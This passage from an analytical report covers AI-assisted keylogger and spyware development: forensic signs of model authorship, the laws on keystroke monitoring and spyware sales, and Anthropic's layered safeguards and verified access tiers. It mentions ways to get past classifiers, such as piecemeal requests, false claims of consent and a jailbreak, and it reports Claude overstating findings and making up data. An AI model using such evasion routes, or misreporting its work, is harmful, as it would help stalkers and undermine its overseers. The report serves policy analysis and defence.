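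The other tests are also limited evidence of what current models can do, because R1, GPT-4.1 and the small models in *MalGEN* are all well behind the models available in late 2026. They failed mostly at debugging, which developers of coding agents have worked hardest to improve. The results are best treated as a minimum for what current models could produce if they complied.

### Three attacks with signs of AI authorship

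Investigators of real attacks may recover the malware, but rarely the conversation in which a model wrote it. In three recent cases, security companies concluded from the code alone that a model had probably helped write it.

IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a script that IBM's security researchers found on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026 and named Slopoly. The script is a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a machine. It reported basic information about the server and ran commands sent to it. The criminal group, which IBM tracks as Hive0163, used Slopoly to keep access to the server for more than a week.

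The attackers deployed Slopoly late, after they had installed several other backdoors. IBM X-Force thinks they may have been testing it on a live target. The investigators could not recover the commands the group sent through it, so nobody outside the group knows what Slopoly added to the attack. IBM calls the script "mediocre at best" and suspects from its quality that a less advanced model wrote it, but can't say which one. Some variable names showed a malicious purpose, so IBM infers that the model's safeguards, if it had any, failed.

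The second case involves KONNI, a hacking group linked to North Korea and active since at least 2014. According to Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026), the group sent software developers files that looked like documents from blockchain projects. Opening the file eventually installed a backdoor written in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Check Point believes that an AI system generated the backdoor. Most of the rest of the operation, including how the files launched and the names of some earlier scripts, matched KONNI's past operations.

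The third case comes closest to keylogging, because its payload was PureRAT, a remote access trojan that also steals information. Symantec's *PureRAT* describes an attacker, apparently based in Vietnam, who sent fake job offers. Symantec suspects the attacker wanted recipients to open them at work and planned to sell access to their employers' networks. The signs of AI use were in the scripts that unpacked and launched the malware.

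Some reporting has confused the scripts with the malware they delivered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Emojis in PureRAT's Code Point to AI-Generated Malware Campaign* attributes the emojis to "the code powering PureRAT". Symantec found them in a delivery script and does not claim that a model wrote PureRAT. *From Custom Scripts to Commodity RATs*, by the security company Huntress, describes PureRAT as a commercially available and professionally developed tool. So the attacker seems to have used a ready-made product for the spying and a model for the scripts around it, as one would expect given that ready-made spyware is available.

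In none of the three cases did the investigators identify a keylogger that a model had written.

### How analysts infer AI authorship

The evidence that a model wrote a piece of malware comes from features of the code that are common in models' output and rare in criminals' work. The most obvious are comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. Criminals usually write few or none. In the PureRAT campaign, almost every step of one script had a detailed comment in Vietnamese. Dick O'Brien, an analyst at Symantec, told Infosecurity Magazine that attackers occasionally leave themselves notes, but hardly ever in full sentences.

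Tidy structure is another sign of model-written code. The KONNI backdoor opened with a plain description of what it did and had a separate section for each task. Check Point Research says that clean structure and comments are not enough to show that a model wrote the code. That caution is sensible because many human programmers were taught to write this way.

Placeholder text is stronger evidence that a model wrote a script. When a program needs a value only the user knows, a model tends to leave a gap and a note explaining what to put there. The KONNI script still contained a comment marking a value as "your permanent project UUID" (a UUID is a long identifying code). One of the scripts in the PureRAT campaign contained a reminder to paste in the malicious payload. These notes are addressed to someone else, which is odd in a program someone wrote for themselves. They aren't conclusive, because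 programming tutorials contain similar notes, and an attacker who copied code from one could leave a note in by accident.

Symantec also treats emojis in comments as a sign that a model wrote the code, and attributes them to the social media posts in models' training data. The signs in Slopoly included an unused function, perhaps left over from an earlier draft, and comments that wrongly called the program "polymorphic", meaning able to change its own code.

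Several signs together make a persuasive case, and IBM X-Force says only "likely". But the analysts are relying on experience, and none of these reports mentions a blind test on a mix of human-written and model-written scripts, which would be needed to measure how often they are wrong. The method will also get less reliable as programmers, both honest and criminal, pick up habits from the models they use.

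A more basic limitation is that these signs survive only in scripts, which a computer runs directly from readable text. A compiler translates the programmer's text into instructions for the processor and discards the layout, usually most of the variable names, and the comments, including any placeholder notes and emojis in them. An analyst can still see what the compiled program does, but little of how its author wrote the code.

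All the AI-written parts in the three cases were scripts. Criminals could be using models just as often to write compiled malware, which includes many keyloggers and infostealers, but a model's role in writing a compiled program would usually go unnoticed.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Slopoly, the KONNI backdoor and the PureRAT scripts appear to be malware written with a model. Once the code was written, the attacker no longer needed the model. BlackMamba, by contrast, sent requests to a model while running on the victim's computer. People often call both types "AI malware", but the defences against them differ.

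The best-known real example is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's national cyber response team documented in 2025. Tao Daily's *Black Hat 2025* reports that the team attributed it to APT28, a Russian hacking group, and that the malware queried AI models using stolen credentials for Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models. Tao Daily calls it the first confirmed use of such malware in the wild.

Other examples have been less impressive. Securitricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises an investigation by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, into two samples. One was an infostealer whose connection to GPT-3.5-Turbo did not work, which the summary calls "AI theater". The other used a model to judge whether a computer looked safe to attack before installing its payload. Google reported in November 2025 that criminals were experimenting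 with Gemini to build a "Thinking Robot" module that would rewrite its own code. According to ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow*, the module was still experimental and could not compromise a victim's device.

Malware that depends on a hosted model has to contact the model's provider, who can see the requests and cut off the account or stolen credentials used to make them. The provider can't stop a keylogger this way if its model has already finished writing the code. An installed keylogger also has little use for a model, because recording keystrokes takes no judgement. A model would be more useful for searching the recorded keystrokes, but the attacker can do that later on their own computer.

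### What the providers see

Companies that run models can read what users asked for, evidence that outside investigators lack. Their reports describe how people used the model, and they usually respond to misuse by closing accounts. Tenable notes that OpenAI removed accounts belonging to Chinese and North Korean users it had caught using ChatGPT for malicious purposes. Anthropic banned the 832 accounts in its study.

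In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the most serious case of this kind, though it did not centre on spyware. Anthropic said Chinese spies had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to try to break into 30 large companies and government organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. According to ThreatCluster, people still had to review the agent's work, approve each move to exploit a system and authorise the removal of data. Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Such errors waste attackers' time and may expose them, for instance when they believe they have stolen working passwords but haven't.

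Closing an account stops further help, but the user keeps any code they have already saved. They may also open another account, switch to an open-weight model or pay for a service that criminals sell to each other, such as WormGPT or GhostGPT. Tenable describes these two as malicious models available for a one-time payment or a subscription.

Providers also can't tell whether anyone installed a keylogger their model wrote, because they see only the request and the model's response. Investigators who find an installed keylogger don't know who or what wrote it. Only a few cases have evidence of both the conversation and the installation.

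### Why the cases don't give a rate of misuse

Case reports can't be used to calculate a rate of misuse, because they provide neither a count of harmful programs written with models nor a total to compare it with, such as all the malware found in a given period. Compiled malware doesn't show whether a model helped write it, so any count is too low by an unknown amount. Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and an attack that uses AI in a new way gets more attention than an ordinary phishing campaign.

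Sample counts, by contrast, include too much. When Unit 42 sorted samples of AI-related malware, the largest group was proofs of concept and research code. Many of these programs targeted only the machine they ran on or private network addresses, and many had been uploaded once by a research organisation or university. One ransomware sample demanded payment to an address from which nobody could recover the money. A rising count of "AI malware" could therefore mainly reflect more research on it.

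Such a count would include BlackMamba. It might also include the 977 programs from *MalGEN*, because its researchers submitted them to the scanning service that malware analysts use to collect samples.

### New abilities or faster work?

The companies that investigated the attacks mostly say that AI helped attackers work faster. IBM X-Force agrees with Unit 42 that AI-generated malware is not technically new or sophisticated and mainly reduces the time an attacker needs. TechRadar's *More AI malware has been found* quotes Check Point as saying of KONNI that AI allows "faster iteration, easier customization, and greater flexibility" but does not bring entirely new techniques. These companies sell protection against new threats and have an incentive to emphasize novelty, so their judgement that the code itself is ordinary deserves some weight.

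The code supports them, since a backdoor that reports to a server and waits for commands is an old idea, and Hive0163 already had better backdoors. KONNI had been breaking into computers for more than a decade. For groups like these, a model saves some hours of programming and provides a tool that no scanner has encountered before.

With less skilled attackers, it is harder to tell whether a model sped up their work or gave them a new ability. Symantec argues that AI lowers the barrier for these attackers by helping them write code and build toolkits. If the attacker behind the PureRAT campaign could not have written those scripts, the model gave him a new ability. But the scripts alone can't establish that, because a competent programmer in a hurry might also have asked a model for them and left the comments in. An attacker with no skill could also have paid someone to write them.

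The tests suggest that an unskilled person using R1 in a chat window would have needed an expert to finish the keylogger. JAWS-Bench suggests that an agent starting from an empty folder would have given them a running program for roughly two of every five spyware requests, although the program might not have captured anything. Better models have probably narrowed the gap between these results and a working keylogger since then. None of these studies measured uplift directly by comparing beginners who had a model with beginners who had only a search engine.

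The espionage campaign with Claude Code is the strongest candidate for something new, because people could hand over so much of the work and stepped in mainly to check and approve it. A well-staffed team could try to break into 30 organisations without AI, so the techniques need not have been new. Handing over work in this way helps very little with putting a keylogger on one laptop, but it helps much more with placing spyware in dozens of companies, because the agent assists with delivery as well as the code.

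## When keystroke monitoring is lawful

Whether using a keylogger is lawful depends mainly on the people involved, and much less on the code. A program that captures keystrokes and saves them to a file could serve all six of the users below with small changes, such as adding or removing an icon. The rules vary between countries and US states, but the outcome tends to depend on who owns the device, who has consented, who has been notified, who has authority to permit the monitoring, and what it is for.

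| Use | Whose device | Who has to agree or know | What would usually make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's disclosed monitoring | The employer's | Staff know, through a notice or policy | Hiding it where the law requires notice, or extending it to an employee's own phone |
| Parental controls | The family's | A parent can usually decide for a young child | Using it on the other parent or an adult child |
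| Usability research | The participant's or the laboratory's | The participant agrees before recording starts | Recording people who never agreed, or more than they agreed to |
| Authorised penetration test | The client's | The client agrees; its staff may not know | Going outside the systems the client listed |
| Malware course | A laboratory machine | The students using it know | Running the program on anyone else's machine |
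| Stalking | The victim's, or a shared one | Nobody agrees | The secret monitoring itself |

Owning a device is not enough to make keystroke monitoring on it lawful. A husband who paid for the family laptop does not automatically have his wife's consent to record what she types on it, or the consent of the people who write to her. Justia's *Luis v. Zang* (2016) summarises the case of an Ohio man who secretly installed a monitoring program called WebWatcher on his wife's computer and used her messages with a Florida man, Luis, as leverage in their divorce. Luis, who had never used the computer, sued and settled with every defendant except Awareness, the program's manufacturer. In 2016 a federal appeals court let his claim against Awareness go ahead.

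Notice can also fall short of consent. In a lawsuit described in internetcases' *Website operator not liable under Wiretap Act*, customers of Carnival Cruise Line objected to Clarity, a Microsoft tool that records how visitors use a website. They alleged that the site collected every keystroke. Carnival pointed to its cookie banner, but that was not enough to get the case dismissed. Even usability research, which seems the most harmless use in the table, can lead to a lawsuit if the researchers don't ask clearly for consent.

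In a penetration test, the client's authority mostly takes the place of the consent that other monitoring relies on. The client can permit testers to enter its own systems without warning each employee, but it can't permit them to search an employee's personal phone. Purpose also matters, but a good purpose rarely makes up for missing permission.

### Does recording keystrokes count as interception?

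The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intentionally intercept electronic communications. According to Covington's *Key Issues in Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) Litigation* (2020), courts have concluded that the Act applies only if someone acquires the contents while the communication is being transmitted. Keystroke logging does not fit this rule well because people type a message before they send it.

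A federal court in California considered the use of a hardware keylogger in *U.S. v. Ropp* (2004). Larry Ropp, who worked at an insurance company, had put the device on the cable between a secretary's keyboard and her computer. He wanted evidence of practices at the company that he alleged were illegal, according to ASIS International's *Keystroke Loggers Catch a Break* (2005). A grand jury indicted him for attempted interception, and prosecutors presented the case as the first federal prosecution over a hardware keylogger, The Register (2004) reported.

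Ropp's lawyers argued that the device captured emails while the secretary was preparing them, before any transmission. They added that the Act covers only transmissions on a system that affects interstate or foreign commerce. The government replied that the computer logged on to the company's national network every day, so signals from the keyboard were part of interstate commerce.

Judge Gary Feess dismissed the charge on the commerce point. Stanford CIS (2005) explains that he relied on two earlier decisions, *Scarfo* and *Councilman*. In *Scarfo*, a court had found that the Act applied only to signals that passed through the modem and over a telephone or cable line. Keystrokes travelling from the keyboard to the processor had not yet passed through the modem.

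Ropp's case is weak authority for anyone who wants to use a keylogger. One trial judge decided it, and Kerr, a law professor, thought at the time that his approach was wrong. The full appeals court reversed the result in *Councilman* in 2005. Even if Feess was right, he ruled on only one federal statute. He did not decide whether Ropp had broken state law or the laws on unauthorised access to computers, and his ruling gives little protection to someone whose program also copies emails as they arrive.

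### The laws on making and supplying the tools

Other laws cover making, selling or obtaining the tools, even if no one has yet recorded a keystroke. These laws have to distinguish spying tools from ordinary software, and the three main examples do this differently.

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) is the current official edition of the 2001 Budapest Convention. Article 6 requires member countries to criminalise producing, selling, obtaining or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for committing certain computer crimes, if the accused intends that someone use it for such a crime. These crimes include illegal access and illegal interception. Interception in the Convention extends to data moving within a single computer, so the gap in *Ropp* would be less of a problem. Article 6 excludes liability for people who do not intend the program to be used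 for such a crime, such as those doing authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

US law puts more weight on design. Section 2512 of title 18 (published by GovInfo) makes it a crime to make, ship, possess or sell a device while "knowing or having reason to know" that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The accused does not have to intend that anyone spy. Advertising any device as a means of secret interception can also be an offence, even if the device has an innocent design.

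According to McCullagh (2018), Congress passed section 2512 in 1968 on the premise that making the tools harder to get would reduce illegal wiretapping. People who object that keyloggers are freely available dispute that premise. The section has exceptions for communications companies and government bodies but no general exception for security testers, who have to rely on the word "primarily". In *United States v. Schweihs*, quoted in *United States v. Herring*, an appeals court held that Congress had deliberately excluded equipment designed for regular use in "varied nonsurreptitious activities", even if people could also use it secretly.

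Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, under the heading *Computer misuse offences*, covers any "article", including any program, whatever it was designed to do. Liability depends on the person's state of mind. It is an offence to make or supply a program intending it to be used for a computer crime, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. It is also an offence to obtain a program intending to use it for such a crime or planning to pass it on for one. The older text reproduced in UNODC's *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence* covered obtaining a program only with a view to supplying it, whereas the present law also covers obtaining one for one's own use in a crime.

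The three laws treat a lecturer who writes a hidden keylogger for a malware course differently. Under the Convention, she commits no offence because she doesn't intend a crime. UK law also protects her if she gives the program only to her students, but she takes more of a risk if she posts it publicly and believes that strangers are likely to misuse it. Her teaching purpose counts for less under US law, where the test is what the program's design makes it primarily useful for. She could cite *Ropp* and argue that a program which records only typing doesn't intercept communications, but relying on that argument might be risky.

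The UK text is the strictest for a man who asks a language model for a keylogger to put on his partner's laptop. If he plans to use the program for unauthorised access, he may commit an offence as soon as he obtains it, even if he never installs it. The model would receive only his request.

### How the FTC judged CyberSpy and SpyFone

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against a business practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller intended a crime. It has used the unfairness test against two companies whose products logged keystrokes.

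CyberSpy, a Florida company, had sold a keylogger called RemoteSpy since at least August 2005. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), the FTC alleged that CyberSpy promised customers they could "SPY ON ANYONE. FROM ANYWHERE" and taught them to disguise the program as an innocent email attachment. The program sent its records to CyberSpy's servers every ten minutes, and customers could read them by logging in to a website. The FTC's case rested on a combination of five features:

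- Someone other than the computer's owner or authorised user could deploy the program remotely.
- It could be installed without that person's knowledge and consent.
- It recorded every keystroke, along with other activity.
- Whoever deployed it could read the record.
- The owner or authorised user could not readily find or remove it.

CyberSpy replied that RemoteSpy had legitimate uses. In its *Preliminary Injunctive Order* (2008), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that this "may well be true" and gave the example of a parent monitoring a child. But CyberSpy had aimed its advertising and instructions at secret installation on other people's computers, and the court decided that this outweighed the legitimate uses. It restricted how CyberSpy could market the program but did not ban it.

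The *Stipulated Final Order for Permanent Injunction* (2010) settled the case without CyberSpy admitting wrongdoing, and turned the facts that decide legality into software requirements. Before installation, RemoteSpy had to display a notice of at least 600 by 400 pixels that named the program, explained what it did and asked for express consent. By default, it also had to put icons on the desktop and in the system tray. Purchasers could turn off the notice and icons only by entering an administrator's username and password, which the program had to check against the computer. They also had to promise to tell anyone who used the computer that RemoteSpy could monitor them.

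Digital Trends' *FTC Settle with CyberSpy Software Over Keylogger* objected that people could still install the program secretly. That overlooks the default icons, but the criticism is sound for anyone who already has access to the machine. The checks were better at stopping strangers than at protecting people from someone in their own home. An abusive husband may well know the administrator's password. Even without it, he could sit at his wife's computer, accept the notice himself and disable the icons. The order also exempted a second CyberSpy product that had to be installed locally and gave no remote access to its records.

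The FTC was stricter with SpyFone, a family of phone-monitoring apps. The most expensive subscription, at $299.95 a year, included a keylogger. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the purchaser needed physical access to the phone to install the app and had to turn off some of its security settings. Once installed, the app had no icon and appeared in the phone's settings as "System Service".

SpyFone advertised its apps for monitoring children and employees. The FTC called this a pretext because parents and employers would not typically want to send fake text messages that seemed to come from the monitored phone, or to weaken the phone's security when safer products were on sale. It also alleged that the company had done nothing to ensure that purchasers used the apps lawfully. The first count against SpyFone concerned a failure to prevent secret use, whereas CyberSpy's offence had been to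 promote it.

In 2021 the FTC banned SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business (FTC, 2021). Zuckerman agreed to the order, but in June 2025 he asked the agency to lift it, arguing that SpyFone had closed and the order burdened his new businesses. The FTC refused that December, finding that he had failed to comply for a time and that his new companies collected significant amounts of personal information.

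### The pcTattletale prosecution

Criminal cases against spyware sellers are rare. In January 2026 Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty in the first successful US prosecution of a stalkerware operator since 2014, according to The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution*. His software secretly recorded videos of everything that happened on a victim's phone or computer, including typed messages.

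Malwarebytes' *pcTattletale founder pleads guilty as US cracks down on stalkerware* (2026) notes that Fleming's company presented itself as a seller of software for monitoring employees and children, and that its website warned customers not to break the law. The evidence against him came largely from what he told customers. He made a video about catching a dishonest spouse, and he gave a banner reading "Cheating Husband?" to an undercover agent posing as a marketer. When the agent then posed as a woman who wanted to put the app on her boyfriend's phone, Fleming offered to help.

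Reports of the charges differ. Malwarebytes lists computer hacking and conspiracy as well as selling spyware, while The Record describes a single count. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*, which quotes the plea agreement, also describes a single charge of making, possessing or selling a device primarily for secret interception. That charge matches section 2512, and the case shows that prosecutors can apply a 1968 law about devices to an app.

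In April 2026 a judge gave Fleming supervised release and a $5,000 fine. An undercover agent had paid $99.99 for a subscription covering three devices, so the fine equals the price of about 50 subscriptions. The maker of StealthGenie, who was convicted in 2014, also avoided prison but was fined $500,000. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Record that she could count on one hand the companies that had faced consequences, and that US authorities cannot reach many operators. She still expects the plea to deter sellers in the United States.

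### What a model can see in a request

Fleming's customers told him whose phone they wanted to monitor, but a person asking a language model for a keylogger can leave that out or lie about it. The conversation alone can't establish ownership, consent or authority, because a stalker can type "this is my own laptop" as easily as the owner can. Developers can look for supporting context, but any context the user types can also be false.

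A model is also less able than CyberSpy was to enforce conditions. CyberSpy could build a password check into a finished product and prevent recording from starting without it. A model usually gives the user source code, and anyone who can edit text may be able to delete the notice or the check.

By contrast, the request shows a model whether someone wants the program to hide, resist removal or send its records away without telling the person at the keyboard. The FTC's cases suggest two ways to use this information. The first is to consider the features together, because CyberSpy's product was suspicious for its combination of features, several of which are common in ordinary software. The second is to compare the features with the product's stated purpose, which SpyFone's didn't fit. A request for a parental control app that can send fake messages from the child's phone has the same mismatch.

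A keylogger's features distinguish open monitoring from secret monitoring fairly well. An employer who has told the staff, or a researcher whose volunteers have signed a consent form, can accept a visible icon. They lose little if a model offers them a version that displays a notice and doesn't hide itself, but a stalker loses the concealment he most needs. The parent of a teenager is a harder case, because some parents want to monitor secretly and may be allowed to.

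But a keylogger's features do not reliably show intent, whether they look suspicious or harmless. A jealous partner may need only a basic keylogger, and can request one without mentioning concealment or secret transmission. Ropp's device was hardware on a cable, so examining software features would have revealed nothing about it. A model that relied on features alone would miss these cases.

It would also stop some people with a legitimate reason to ask. Authorised testers may need a program that hides itself and sends data out unnoticed, though some tests don't require this. To check whether security software detects keystroke capture, a tester could use a program that discards each keystroke immediately, or run the test on a machine where someone types only invented text. But in a full rehearsal of an attack, the client wants to know whether an intruder could collect data and get it out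 of the network undetected. The code for that rehearsal may be the same as the intruder's, and the model can't tell from the request whether the tester has a contract permitting it.

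## How developers decide what to allow

Because a model can't check a tester's contract, developers use five layers of control rather than relying on the model alone. They set rules in a usage policy, train the model to refuse, add safety classifiers, monitor accounts, and loosen the safeguards for people whose identity and security work they have checked. Each layer uses different information, so a request that gets past one may still be stopped by the next. Anthropic has published enough of its rules for readers to trace how all five apply to a keylogger request.

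### The usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses its models, including through another company's app. The current version is dated November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Three of its bans matter for keyloggers. Users may not create or distribute malware. They may not create or install tools designed to monitor devices or intercept communications without the system owner's authorisation. They also may not track a person's online activities or communications without that person's consent, or build tools for doing so.

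The policy protects a device's owner by banning unauthorised monitoring tools, and the person using it by banning tracking. A husband who owns the family laptop could claim that he authorised the monitoring, but he would still be breaking the policy because his wife hasn't consented.

Anthropic's policy on consent is in places stricter than the law. Employers who give proper notice can often monitor staff lawfully without each person's consent. Anthropic allows tracking that people have agreed to, such as an app they have opted in to, but lists no exception for parents or for employers who only give notice. Read literally, the ban would cover a parental control app that a teenager objects to, though it is unclear whether Anthropic would enforce it that way.

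Anthropic's policy explicitly exempts lawful security research, testing and tool development on systems that users own or operate, or that the owner has authorised them to work on. As written, this allows a tester with a client's permission to develop a keylogger. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate.

Anthropic's usage policy gives the company a standard for training its models and grounds for acting against an account, with penalties ranging from a warning to termination. The policy can't detect violations, and someone who intends to break it can hide that intention, so enforcement depends on the other safeguards.

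### Refusal training

A model bases its response on the request, anything the user says about its purpose, and any files they share. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to recognise attempts to generate malicious code and to distinguish discussion of a sensitive subject from an attempt to cause harm. A model can also fulfil part of a request, for instance by explaining how keyloggers work without writing one.

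A trained model can be misled by false statements, and it sometimes helps even when the harm is plain. Anthropic (2026) tested four recent Claude models as coding agents, without the extra safeguards in its products, on cyber requests that violated its policy. The models refused between 81.0 and 88.5 percent of the requests. Even the strictest model failed to refuse about one in nine, which is a good reason to add a second check.

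### The four categories of cyber use

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, and the company can run several at once, each to detect a different kind of harm. In its 2025 account, Anthropic says that when a classifier flags a possible attempt to generate malware, the company can add instructions that steer the main model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

In its July 2026 list for Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign.

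| Category | Examples | Reason for the boundary | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing or debugging spyware, evading security software, moving stolen data off a device | Attackers gain far more than defenders do | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, keeping access to a system | Professionals do this work daily, and only the context separates it from an attack | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
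| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | The work tends towards defence | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Reverse engineering malware, security education, log analysis | There is little or no chance of abuse | Allow, and treat a block as a probable mistake |

Authorisation matters most in the high-risk category. For prohibited uses, Anthropic made no exception on Fable 5 even for people with permission.

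Analysts reverse engineer malware to work out what a finished program does. A criminal writing the program may look at the same code, but wants to make it work. An analyst's question about how a sample hides itself is benign, but a request to fix the error that makes the sample crash is a request to debug malware, which is prohibited. General education is also benign, and Anthropic's examples include widely known practices of the kind found in textbooks or on Wikipedia. The line between benign and prohibited uses is close to the one Young and Moody draw between knowledge requests and code requests.

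A keylogger fits only partly into these categories. Anthropic's list has no entry for capturing keystrokes or saving them to a file. Anthropic prohibits sending stolen data to another device and evading security software, and it classes persistence, which includes making a program survive a restart, as high-risk dual use. A request for all five functions together is clearly a request for spyware. If someone asks only for capture and storage, the classifier has to infer from the rest of the conversation whether the program is meant for spying.

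### What a wider safety margin costs

No classifier can sort every request correctly, so Anthropic has to decide which mistakes it prefers. It uses a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. With a wide margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 of every 10,000 security requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 40 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 48 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. The wider margin therefore blocks eight more harmful requests and 800 more harmless ones, or 100 more harmless requests blocked for each additional harmful one.

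A wider margin also makes a block weaker evidence against the person blocked. In the example, two in seven blocked requests are harmful when the margin is narrow, compared with about one in 20 when it is wide. This may be why the Anthropic policy tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

Blocking 100 legitimate users makes sense only if it prevents enough harm. It may be worthwhile if each extra harmful request caught would have produced a working exploit for an unknown flaw in hospital software, but it is harder to justify for a basic keylogger that anyone can download.

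Anthropic varies the margin by model. It set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and a narrower one for Claude Opus 5, which is less capable. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model's classifiers trigger 85 percent less often than Fable's and let users analyse source code, but not search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Cyber Security News adds that Opus 5 blocks penetration testing and exploit generation by default. The same request for help with a security test may therefore succeed with one Claude model and fail with another.

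Blocks can be more disruptive when they depend on earlier messages in the conversation. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints from security researchers in April that once the system flagged something in a conversation as a violation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, and they had to restart the session. A classifier that ignored earlier messages would be easy to fool, because someone could ask for a keylogger in pieces that look harmless separately. But if an analyst pastes in a malware sample at the start, a classifier that does consider earlier messages may block harmless requests for the rest of the conversation.

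A wide margin also makes jailbreaks harder to judge, since a technique can get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic says this happened in the dispute that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026. It says its tests of its own product showed that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work that the safeguards had blocked out of caution. It also says that every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

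### Monitoring accounts

Classifiers check requests as they arrive, and account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, even when no single message seems alarming. In a method Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, a system condenses each interaction into a summary, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse. The company also looks for unusual spikes in activity and follows hacker forums and other places where criminals discuss its models.

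This layer is best suited to catching a coding agent that builds spyware in dozens of small steps. But it is slow, so the user may have saved the finished program by the time investigators notice a pattern. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that total covers all violations, so it doesn't show how many of those users wanted malware.

An abusive partner who asks only once leaves no pattern for monitoring to detect. How long data is kept also matters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a default retention period of 30 days for Mythos model data kept for safety monitoring, and a well-hidden keylogger could easily go unnoticed by the victim for longer than that.

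### Verified access

The layers described so far apply to every user in the same way. With verified access, the developer checks who a user is before they make a request, then loosens some safeguards for them. The model can stay the same. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 with the same underlying model, but lifted safeguards in some areas on Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. It has kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions.

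In October 2026, Anthropic revised its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. The program now has three tiers and includes the Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, developing offensive tools and exploits | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
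| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration details and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication. For Red Team Access, it must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outgoing network traffic. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

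Red teams, which organisations employ or hire to attack them as a real intruder would, have to show a record of such work. An established testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted document or client reference from the past 12 months. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

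These checks establish who the testers are and what they usually do, but not whether they have permission to monitor a particular laptop. A tester with Red Team Access could still ask for a tool and use it on a former partner. Anthropic requires data retention from almost everyone in the program, so it would be more likely to trace that tester than an anonymous user, but probably only after the misuse.

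Approval covers an organisation's own systems by default. A firm that tests its customers' systems needs a second approval and may give them only finished work that its staff have reviewed. Anthropic explains in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from direct access to a model, because a malicious user can try to steer it. A customer who receives only a list of suggested patches can't ask the model for an exploit. The same would apply to a test involving a keylogger, where the client needs a report on whether the defences worked but doesn't need the program.

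Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes OpenAI's rollout of its cyber-capable models as similar to Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI already had a trusted-access program, while Anthropic's plan for its Mythos-class models was still pending. Both companies therefore decide which users to trust as well as which requests to allow, though two programs with the same structure could still set different limits on spyware.

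### May an authorised red team have spyware written?

Anthropic lists six things that no tier permits: extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, large-scale destruction of data or devices, physical damage, and any request in which the user states a malicious aim. Neither spyware nor malware in general is on the list.

The earlier rules were clearer. Under a July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, prohibited uses such as mass data exfiltration and ransomware stayed blocked even for approved users. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a security practitioner, describes getting approval for dual-use work within a few days but still being unable to write ransomware. Anthropic's July categories also prohibited spyware, so the natural reading was that it stayed blocked for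 verified users too.

The October rules could be read as either allowing or banning keyloggers for Red Team Access users. Red Team Access covers "offensive tool development" and imitating real attackers, who often record keystrokes. The usage policy also exempts authorised tool development. Several of the six bans concern the damage an attack does, such as destroyed data or extorted money, which suggests that Anthropic may have moved away from banning types of tool for these users. A red team would struggle to imitate a competent intruder without any of the tools on the July list of prohibited uses.

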